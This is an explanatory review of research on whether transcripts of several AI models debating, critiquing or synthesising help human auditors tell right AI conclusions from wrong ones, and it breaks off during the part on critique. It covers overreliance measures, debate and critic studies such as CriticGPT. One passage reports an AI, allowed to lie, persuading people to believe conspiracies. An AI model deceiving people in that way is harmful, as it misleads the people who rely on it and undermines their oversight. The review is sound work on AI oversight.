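# Do Deliberation Transcripts from Several AI Models Help People Check AI Conclusions?

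## What is a multi-model deliberation transcript, and how is its value to an auditor measured?

A multi-model deliberation transcript is the written record of several AI models answering, criticising or debating one question. The models are usually large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and together they form a panel. The auditor is the person who is given the transcript and must decide whether to accept the conclusion. In experiments on AI debate, this person is called the judge.

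Companies and universities began recommending such panels to ordinary users in late 2025 and 2026, often claiming that several models together make it easier to see what to believe. Few experiments have tested this claim directly on human readers. Most of the evidence comes from related research on written explanations by a single AI, critiques, debates before human judges, panels of AI advisers, and people's long-studied tendency to trust automated systems too much.

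### The formats

In the simplest format, two or more models answer the same question without seeing each other's replies. The reader gets all the answers side by side and has to compare them.

Critique adds a step in which a second model receives the question and the first model's answer, then lists the answer's faults. The first model sometimes revises its answer in response. The reader sees the answer with the objections attached. Critics can also rank several answers at once.

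In a debate, two AI debaters defend opposing answers before a judge. The designers assign the sides, so a debater may have to argue for an answer it would not have given. If the two answers exclude each other, at least one of them is false. The debaters take turns for a set number of rounds, and then the judge picks an answer. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time, or with open consultancy, in which one AI argues for the answer it considers right. Open consultancy is the closest of the three to ordinary chatbot use.

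In a discussion towards consensus, no model is assigned an answer. Each model writes an opening answer, reads the others and replies, and it may change its answer. The discussion ends when the panel agrees, votes or runs out of turns. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, built committees of two or three models that worked this way. At each turn, a member replied to one earlier contribution, rated its agreement with that contribution on a four-point scale, and restated its current answer.

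In the last format, another model reads the parallel answers and writes a single synthesis to be used in their place. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) split this job into two steps in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. An analyst model sorts three independent answers under headings that include agreements, disagreements, calculations and named sources. A writer model then composes the final answer from the question and the analyst's notes, without seeing the three original answers. A synthesis is much quicker to read than the answers behind it, but it can lose some of their content.

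### What existing systems show the reader

Working systems mix these formats. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published the code for his LLM Council in November 2025 (Language Log, *LLM Council*, 2025). VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy* describes three stages. First, four models (by default GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) answer the question in parallel. Each model then receives the others' answers with the names removed and ranks them for accuracy and insight. Finally, a "chairman" model uses the question, answers and rankings to write one reply.

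Karpathy wrote the program to help him read books, did not claim it was useful for auditing, and said he would not support it. He compared the panel's rankings with his own. The models consistently ranked GPT-5.1 first and Claude last, while Karpathy found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini. This is one person's opinion of commentary on book chapters, and it concerns style more than truth. It is still a useful caution for anyone reading a ranking in a transcript, which records the models' preferences and may differ from a human reader's ranking of the same answers.

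Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, made stronger claims for Model Council, a feature it launched in February 2026. According to the CIOL news article *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*, the feature runs a query through three models at once, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A synthesiser model then reviews the responses, resolves conflicts where it can and produces one answer that marks where the models agree and disagree. Perplexity advertises verification as one use of the feature, and advises users that they can move faster when the models agree but should investigate further when they don't.

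This rule saves an auditor effort if agreement is a good sign of correctness, but it directs attention away from every case of wrong unanimity, in which all members of the panel give the same wrong answer. Engelland's article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, *Why consensus is not verification*, warns that agreement between models often reflects shared blind spots, yet it closes by telling executives that agreement among their AI advisers is their "green light". A busy reader can probably slip back into the rule in the same way, even after reading the warning.

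Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a feature of the same name that gives users a fuller record. According to Microsoft's support page, GPT and Claude research agents each write a report on the same question. The user gets both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes alone. The page says this lets users choose or combine outputs "with higher confidence". Higher confidence helps an auditor only if it is confidence in the right reports, and the page cites no test of that.

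ADEPT, an experimental ethics panel built at the University of Oxford, produces an even more detailed record. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) asked the panel to recommend one of four rules for allocating 32 available ventilators among 58 patients who would need them within 72 hours. Six personas, including an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a consequentialist, make opening statements, write rebuttals and cast secret ballots with reasons. A "summariser" then writes a one-page digest. The program saves every prompt, speech and vote. Zohny ran the debate twice, changing two of the six personas between runs. Both panels voted four to two for the same rule, a ranking by prognosis with a weighted lottery to break ties, but different personas formed the majority each time. Three of the four personas who sat on both panels changed their votes.

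Zohny claims in *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post on the system, that because the program logs every utterance, reviewers can trace how a recommendation emerged and which arguments swayed whom. The paper is more cautious, acknowledging that users cannot fully audit the reasoning behind a persona's words. In its example, the consequentialist switched sides in the second debate after assigning figures to the cost of lawsuits and lost public trust, with no explanation of where those figures came from.

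ADEPT also differs from the case of an auditor checking the work of several models. OpenAI's o3 played all six parts, so they differed in their instructions but not in their training. The question had no agreed right answer. Zohny judged the system by the diversity of its justifications, the traceability of its process and its sensitivity to who sat on the panel, and no auditor used the record to accept or reject anything.

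### A better answer and a better auditor

Claims made for panels conflate two goals, improving the answer and making a person better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Qian draws the same distinction within research on debate, between work in which models exchange and revise responses to improve their joint output and work in which a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers that the judge could not produce or verify alone. Duke University's guide *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning Verification and Decision Making* (2026) blurs the two goals. It sensibly denies that a council can force the truth out of a model, and recommends using one to improve "the process around an answer", but then credits that improved process with helping humans judge better. Better human judgment is a separate effect that needs its own evidence.

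The study by Wu and colleagues measured the quality of answers, using AI judges to score each final answer against a rubric. On 100 research tasks, their council scored 70.98 out of 100, against 64.81 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its lead over the best single model, Claude Opus 5 at 70.52, was too small to distinguish from chance. A reviewer can open the analyst's saved notes and find where a claim or qualification dropped out. Only an experiment with reviewers could show whether they would do this and whether they would reject more wrong answers as a result.

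Confusing the goals can also spoil a test. Suppose a single model is right on 80 questions out of 100 and a panel is right on 88. A person who accepts every answer will score 80% with the single model and 88% with the panel without checking anything. To learn whether the transcript helps, an experimenter has to give all auditors the same conclusions to judge and show the transcript to only some of them.

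### The outcome measures

Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the share of conclusions that the auditor correctly accepts or rejects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and 16 of them reported accuracy. Its weakness is that it combines two different skills, accepting right conclusions and rejecting wrong ones.

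Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. The error detection rate is the share of wrong AI conclusions that the auditor rejects. An auditor who accepts 60% of the wrong conclusions has an error detection rate of 40%.

False trust is the share of accepted conclusions that are wrong. It counts the same mistakes as overreliance but has a different denominator, and it matters most to people who later act on the accepted conclusions. For example, a hospital that follows every recommendation its auditor accepts wants to know how many of them are wrong. False trust falls when the AI improves, even if the auditor gets no better at spotting errors, so it is not enough on its own to measure auditing.

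The deference baseline is the AI's own accuracy, which an auditor would match by accepting all of its conclusions. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who follow every suggestion of an accurate system will perform well, but they are merely complying with it.

A little algebra shows how these quantities fit together. Let *p* be the share of AI conclusions that are right, *h* the share of right conclusions that the auditor accepts, and *d* the error detection rate. Then

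accuracy = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

When the AI is right 80% of the time, *h* counts four times as heavily as *d*. As the AI becomes more accurate, its remaining errors count for less in the accuracy score, even though catching them is the reason for having an auditor. By this formula, an auditor beats the deference baseline of accepting every conclusion only by rejecting more wrong conclusions than right ones.

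Other common measures don't account for correctness. The agreement fraction measures how often people end up agreeing with the AI, and the switch fraction measures how often they change their first answer after seeing its advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers compare the joint accuracy of person and AI with that of the person alone. This comparison does account for correctness, but a person can improve on their own accuracy just by copying an AI that is better at the task.

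Ratings of trust and confidence are even weaker evidence of good checking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that when human judges discussed a case among themselves after a debate, their mean confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%, while their accuracy was effectively unchanged (63.0% before, 62.2% after). These judges were talking with each other rather than reading a discussion between models, but an evaluation that measured only their confidence would have recorded an improvement.

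Experiments also differ from audits in ways that affect the measurements. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants answered the question themselves, then saw the AI's advice and could revise their answer. This design allows a finer measure called relative self-reliance, which is how often people who start with the right answer keep it after seeing wrong advice. The measure excludes cases where the person and the AI both start out wrong, and auditors working outside their expertise will meet many such cases. Auditors also often see the AI's conclusion before forming their own. The error detection rate suits auditing better because it counts all the wrong conclusions, whatever the auditor would have answered unaided. Most participants in the reviewed studies were lay people or crowd workers, so it is somewhat uncertain how well the results apply to professional auditors.

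### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI system delivers 100 conclusions, 80 right and 20 wrong. An auditor who sees only the answers accepts 64 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. With a deliberation transcript attached to the same conclusions, the auditor accepts 76 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. The last column shows the results if the auditor accepted every conclusion.

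| | Answer alone | With transcript | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right conclusions accepted (of 80) | 64 | 76 | 80 |
| Wrong conclusions accepted (of 20) | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 78% | 80% |
| Error detection rate | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| False trust | 16% | 19% | 20% |

With the transcript, the auditor's accuracy rose by six points, but the number of errors they caught fell from 8 to 2. Accuracy rose only because the auditor accepted more conclusions, 12 more that were right and 6 more that were wrong. Reporting accuracy alone would therefore make the transcript look like a success. On every row of the table, the transcript moved the auditor closer to the last column.

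The auditor became worse at telling right conclusions from wrong ones when given the transcript. With the answer alone, they accepted 80% of the right conclusions and 60% of the wrong ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. With the transcript, they accepted 95% and 90%, a gap of 5. Needless rejections did fall from 16 to 4, which partly supports the idea that the auditor had been too suspicious and that the transcript corrected this. But the remaining rejections were no more accurate, since one in three was of a wrong conclusion both before (8 of 24) and after (2 of 6).

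How bad this is depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose accepting a wrong conclusion is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The total harm is then 12*k* + 16 with the answer alone, 18*k* + 4 with the transcript, and 20*k* for accepting everything. All three are equal at *k* = 2. If *k* is higher, as it would be in medicine or safety reviews, the auditor does best with the answer alone. If *k* is lower, the organisation does best to drop the audit and accept everything. In this example, the transcript is never better than both alternatives, even though it raised accuracy and took no time to read.

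### Why a reader might expect help, or harm

Transcripts could help auditors because an error is easier to recognise than to find. An auditor who reads a single fluent answer has to think of possible mistakes unprompted. A second model may point out a mistake, or give a different figure that prompts the auditor to recheck the source. In the ventilator debate, the disability-rights persona objected that the prognosis scores came from studies of non-disabled patients, which someone reading only a recommendation might never consider. Zohny adds that this claim would itself need checking, but the auditor at least knows what to check.

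Disagreement can also warn an auditor that an answer may be wrong, even if it doesn't show who is right. If three models give three different answers, at least two are wrong, and an auditor who knew nothing else would have reason to slow down. This warning is useful only if the disagreement reflects real doubt about the answer, and it may reflect the models' instructions instead. Qian told committee members to be friendly or hostile in their replies on 50 opinion questions. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement, depending on the committee, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. Yet in every configuration, members ended with the option they had started with in more than 90% of comparisons. The study shows that the designer's choices partly determine how much conflict appears in a transcript. But the questions had no correct answers and the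 study did not test auditors, so it cannot show how often such disagreement would mislead one.

The first objection to deliberation transcripts is their length. In the council built by Wu and colleagues, the analyst's notes averaged 7,150 words and the final answers 4,746, so an auditor checking an answer against the notes would have to read nearly 12,000 words per question, not counting the three original answers. Many auditors will skim, and a long, orderly record may mainly give them the impression that someone has been thorough.

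Fluency makes this worse because a transcript that only imitates careful examination can look like a record of one. One persona in the ventilator debate backed its claims about moral distress and public confidence with two academic citations, and Zohny found both attributions inaccurate. Nothing in the log distinguished them from accurate ones. Each added speech might help the auditor find an error, but it also needs checking itself.

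Apparent consensus can also mislead an auditor. People reasonably give weight to several advisers who reach the same view separately, but models can make correlated errors, meaning they err on the same questions more often than chance would predict. A panel played by a single model is the extreme case. Zohny's two panels had different members but returned the same majority for the same rule. He points out that this could just as easily reflect a leaning in the one model that played every member as a robust finding.

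## Do written explanations help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones?

A deliberation transcript consists largely of explanations, in which each model gives an answer and then its reasons. Researchers have studied single explanations for years, usually by showing people an AI's answer with or without its reasons and counting how often they accept it. These experiments involve one model and often only a paragraph of text, whereas an auditor would read a record of several models, but they measure whether people reject more wrong answers when they can read the reasons. The results below come from human readers, except where AI checkers are named.

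### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

In early studies, people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but the explanations may have helped only by persuading people to copy the AI more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked again at those studies and found that the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by always copying it.

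Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people couldn't improve just by copying it. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw its recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments, because no automatic method produced usable ones.

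On the beer reviews, the AI's recommendation and confidence score raised people's accuracy from 82% to 89%. With an explanation added, accuracy was 88%. The average barely changed because explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The logic questions showed the same pattern. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most readers could see those mistakes unaided and learned to discount the AI. Participants found out after every question whether they had been right, which auditors rarely do.

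One version of the experiment came a little closer to a transcript. When the AI's confidence was low, participants saw support for its second choice as well as its first. They then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as a designer would want. But they still had to work out which answer was right, and their overall accuracy did not measurably improve.

### The cost of checking

The main reply to this result is that most of the explanations tested gave people nothing they could check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the reader verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the reader must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the reader can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less effort than finding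 a path.

Highlighted words in a review do not help readers check an AI's label in this way. In Fok's example, a film review praises the special effects at length and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights look reasonable and may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to discover that the label is wrong.

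In support, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the AI alone or people alone. In the other 24, explanations brought no clear gain of this kind. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. One of the five successes is also disputed. Bansal and colleagues, who included both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed the same quiz study among those where the AI would have done better alone.

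Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) test the idea more directly through experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat overreliance as a choice about effort. A person can solve the problem, check the AI's reasoning, or accept the answer with almost no effort. If checking takes as much work as solving, many people will do neither. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the problem is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

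In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first study also saw the AI's path highlighted. Seeing the path made people accept wrong suggestions less often on the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no measurable difference on small and medium ones. In later studies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to follow, and also when they earned more for a correct answer. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") was harder to check than a highlighted line because readers had to trace it onto the maze themselves.

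This is good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes, but the maze makes checking unusually easy. Every wrong suggestion came with a path that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path carefully would find the mistake, even with no knowledge of the subject. A wrong argument about a drug interaction or a contract may contain no step that a non-expert could recognise as wrong. The researchers had also predicted a benefit in the medium mazes and did not find one, so an explanation that saves some effort may still not save enough to help.

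On this account, an objection in a deliberation transcript should make checking easier if it names a page, a figure or a line of a calculation, because the auditor knows where to look, but thousands of words of exchange should make checking harder. Fok also proposes a variation on the maze in which several answers might help. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit proves little, since the reader can't compare it with anything. Shortest paths to all three would answer the question. Fok did not test this conjecture. A panel of models could supply such a comparison, provided that each model's case is as easy to check as a line through a maze.

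### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

Modern chatbots explain their answers in fluent prose and often add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of explanations and links in an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity. Theta was right on half the questions. Its answers came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

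| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Error detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The explanation made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as in the earlier work. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The error detection rates are low partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing formats than for estimating how many errors an auditor would catch in practice.

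Adding an explanation to the sources lowered the error detection rate from 31.8% to 23.1%. This matters for transcripts because they surround any evidence the models cite with a great deal of argument. The explanation also made people less curious. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71.4% of participants wrote a follow-up question after seeing a bare answer, compared with 28.2% after an explanation.

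Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source. When people opened a link for a wrong answer, they rejected the answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may exist because those who clicked were already more careful or doubtful. But the sources were mostly accurate, and 45 people wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when a source contradicted it.

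Contradictions within an explanation also helped readers reject wrong answers. Theta claimed, for instance, that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This is the closest Kim and colleagues come to testing the effect of disagreement between models in a transcript. But the contradictions arose naturally, in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so the difference may be because those three questions were easier. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer after noticing one. This matters because panels will sometimes disagree even when their conclusion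 is right.

Before the main experiment, the same researchers watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again using follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, the person's answer stayed the same. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason people gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. The sample is tiny, but the second attempt resembles reading a transcript in that people had more text about the same conclusion.

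### Arguments for and against an answer

If one-sided explanations mainly persuade, a natural remedy is to show readers the case against the answer too. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high-school graduates who could follow technical reasoning but mostly could not solve the problems themselves. They assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants earned a flat fee plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

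All the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Another also saw the full trace, and a third saw a summary of it, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots display. For the fourth group, another DeepSeek model wrote an explanation afterwards, arguing that the answer was right. For the fifth, that second model gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

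| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Error detection rate | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 42.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

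Each error detection rate is 100% minus the published share of wrong answers that people accepted. The accuracies come from the paper's appendix because those figures fit the acceptance rates exactly. The main text gives slightly different accuracies for some groups, including 53.8% for the answer alone and 58.3% for the one-sided argument.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted was 6 percentage points with the answer alone, 15 with the summary, 16 with the one-sided argument, and 21 with either the full trace or the two-sided text. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided text genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The summary and the full trace also led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, though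 the full trace increased the rejection of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. The paper incorrectly describes the two-sided text as the only format that did both.

Explanations also did not increase false trust in this study, although the paper's introduction says that traces and one-sided arguments did. False trust was highest when readers saw only the answer. Readers who saw the one-sided argument accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, but their false trust was lower because they also accepted many more right ones.

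The two-sided text still has the best error detection rate, and its comparison with the one-sided argument is the firmest result in the study. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with the two-sided text (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). In the same model, the differences on wrong answers between the two-sided text and the full trace, the summary or the answer alone were not statistically significant. The percentages imply that readers accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers with the two-sided text and 52 of 96 with the answer alone, and a difference of seven judgments is weak support for using the two-sided text.

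The evidence on accuracy is similarly fragile. In the statistical model, accuracy was higher with the two-sided text than with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032), but the simple difference of 7.3 points has a confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Participants were about as accurate with the two-sided text as with the full trace, but they rejected more answers, both wrong and right. If both groups' rates are accurate, the two-sided text is preferable to the full trace whenever accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. That is a sensible reason for an auditor to prefer it, but it needs support from a larger experiment.

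An example from the study shows why an argument against an answer may be hard to use. The AI gave the correct value of an integral. The argument against its answer described mistakes that somebody might make, such as treating an even function as odd or getting a sign wrong when integrating by parts, but the answer contained none of them. A reader who can't do the integral can't easily tell whether the AI made these mistakes. An instruction to argue against every answer will produce many objections to mistakes the AI didn't make, and transcripts in which a model has to play the opponent will contain them too.

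Readers' helpfulness ratings were also a poor guide to whether the text helped them judge answers correctly. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0% of cases, the two-sided text in 72.4% and the full trace in 56.5%. When readers found the full trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were 55.8% accurate, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% accuracy when they did not. The researchers suggest that poor reasoning made people distrust answers that were often wrong. A confusing record may sometimes be a useful warning, and a well-written synthesis would remove that warning.

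The share of wrong answers in the study was also far higher than many auditors would encounter. If the rates for the two-sided text applied to an AI that was right 90% of the time, readers would reject about a third of its right conclusions. False trust would be about 7%, compared with 10% if they accepted everything. Their accuracy would be 66%, well below the deference baseline of 90%. This is not a forecast, because people would probably become more accepting of a more accurate AI. But it does show how good an auditor's judgment would have to be for rejecting answers based on such a text to be worthwhile.

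An earlier experiment compared the two-sided format with stronger alternatives. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, split into five groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool fact-checkers. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The first group saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs from a search system. The third saw an explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false, and the fourth saw both that explanation and the paragraphs. The fifth saw two GPT-3.5 explanations, one supporting the claim and one refuting it.

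Overall, readers were 74% accurate with the one-sided explanation and 73% accurate with the search results, and they took one minute per claim with the explanation instead of two and a half. But their accuracy with the explanation depended heavily on whether its verdict was right.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
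| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Search results | 79% | 54% |
| Search results and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Showing both sides removed this harm, raising accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56%, but it lowered accuracy by 14 points on claims where the AI was right. GPT-3.5's verdict was right on 78% of the claims, so for every 100 claims the two-sided text would prevent about 5 mistakes and cause about 11. The change would be justified only if accepting a wrong verdict were at least about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. People who read the search results did about as well as those who read the two-sided text when the AI was wrong, and better when it was right, but with 16 people in a group, neither difference was large enough to establish.

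Si and colleagues' experiment also differed from the one with exam problems by giving the two-sided group no AI verdict to defer to. Some of the drop in overreliance may have come from hiding the verdict rather than from adding the opposing argument. The exam study, in which readers saw the verdict as an auditor normally would, found a smaller benefit.

Readers' comments show that in 41.8% of cases they chose the argument that seemed stronger. This worked badly when the false side was equally specific. For example, one text supported the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre was third in all-time wins, while the other correctly said he was fifth. Both sounded certain, and neither gave readers a way to tell which was right, although looking up the ranking would have settled it. In another 26.9% of cases, the model failed to argue the side it was given, so both texts supported the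 same verdict and readers adopted it.

The adversarial format relies on readers finding true arguments more convincing than false ones. Evidence from a different setting suggests that they often won't. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The researchers told the AI that it could lie. Its arguments changed average belief substantially in both directions, and people rated the AI as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy. Very large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against the conspiracy, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. Each participant heard only one side at first, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged the two together.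 Debates in which each side can answer the other may help people identify the truth better than two separate paragraphs do, and separate experiments have tested them.

### Errors that leave nothing to see

Many of the successes so far depended on a visible clue, such as a path through a wall, a conflicting source or two inconsistent figures. In the study by Si and colleagues, when people rejected a wrong one-sided explanation, their most common reason (40.7% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. An explanation can also go wrong by leaving something out, which gives readers no faulty sentence to find.

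In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared these kinds of error directly. They used an AI to write sound step-by-step reasoning about 400 everyday moral situations, each with an image and a short description. They then removed a necessary step from some explanations, introduced a contradiction into others, and in a third set invented a detail found in neither the image nor the description. Each of 800 people read one explanation, said whether it contained an error, and rated how much they agreed with its verdict and how much they trusted the system.

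Readers reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the apparent detections were probably guesses or general disapproval. Across all the explanations, readers reported errors more often when the text was hedged with words such as "might" (50.4%) than when it used words such as "definitely" (40.5%). They trusted the system about equally in both cases.

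People were most likely to miss an error and still report high agreement or trust when the error was an omission. When the AI's verdict matched the label in the researchers' dataset, this happened with 42% of the people who read an explanation with an omission, compared with 11% for contradictions and 9% for invented details. These figures, from the paper's appendix, conflict with the main text, which gives 27.5%, 14.5% and 13.0% for all verdicts together. The appendix gives omission rates of 42% for right verdicts and 35% for wrong ones, so the overall rate can't be as low as 27.5%. Omissions have the highest rate in both sets of figures, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

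Readers were also more likely to report errors when they disagreed with the conclusion. When the verdict matched the dataset's label, 4% reported an error in a sound explanation, compared with 27% when it didn't match. People who report a flaw because they disagree with a verdict may be right to reject it, but they have not necessarily read the reasoning more closely. A wrong conclusion that seems natural is the dangerous case for an auditor, because little in the verdict itself will prompt a second look.

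This study resembles auditing less than the exam and fact-checking experiments do. Its readers looked for flaws in reasoning, whether or not the verdict was right, and moral questions rarely have an answer that everyone accepts. Some of the removed steps may have seemed too obvious to state. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves. However, they found that omissions were the most common error in unedited reasoning from six AI models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations they examined.

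Unlike a single explanation, a transcript could help here because one model may mention what another left out, but only if some model in the panel detects the omission. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six AI checkers, which found 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions. In a separate test, telling an AI checker to look specifically for missing premises raised its detection rate for omissions to 90%, but it then also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

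## Do critiques by other models help reviewers find specific errors?

A critic model lists the faults in another model's answer without having to defend a rival answer, as a debater does. It can point to a line of code or a sentence in a summary for the reviewer to check. Critiques should therefore make checking easier, because the reviewer can examine a suspected fault instead of having to search for it.

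The experiments on critiques cover one part of a deliberation transcript, the objections. Most use a single critic, and in several the reviewers list faults rather than accept or reject a conclusion. The reviewers are human unless identified as AI.

### Faults in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test at OpenAI. The researchers trained a model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Paid labellers then listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

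The summaries came from the model, a person doing the task honestly, and the same person deliberately hiding a flaw. The people who wrote the misleading summaries later checked whether labellers had found the hidden flaw and whether their other complaints were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Labeller alone | Labeller with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid complaints per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
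| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Labellers with critiques found many more of the hidden flaws in about the same time, and their complaints were almost as likely to be valid as those of labellers without critiques. But because they made more complaints, they also made more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23, judging by the averages.

When labellers saw critiques, they also found fault with more of the model's own summaries (78%, compared with 54% without critiques) and rated them lower. The paper's check covered only the misleading summaries, so it is unclear how many of these extra complaints were fair. The critic was also the same model that wrote the summaries, so the study tested self-criticism rather than criticism by a panel.

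Saunders and colleagues chose to study fault-finding partly because they expected it to show the benefit of help most easily. They had first asked people to compare answers, but that task was harder to work with. An auditor's decision is more like comparing answers than listing faults.

### CriticGPT and code review

Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train a critic model called CriticGPT.

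One of CriticGPT's critiques included an objection that was easy to check. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only from a folder called `/safedir`, and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed to that line and warned that a similarly named folder would pass the check. A programmer can confirm this in seconds, since `/safedir2/passwords` also begins with `/safedir`. The same critique exaggerated other issues, for example by suggesting that opening the file only for reading could create vulnerabilities.

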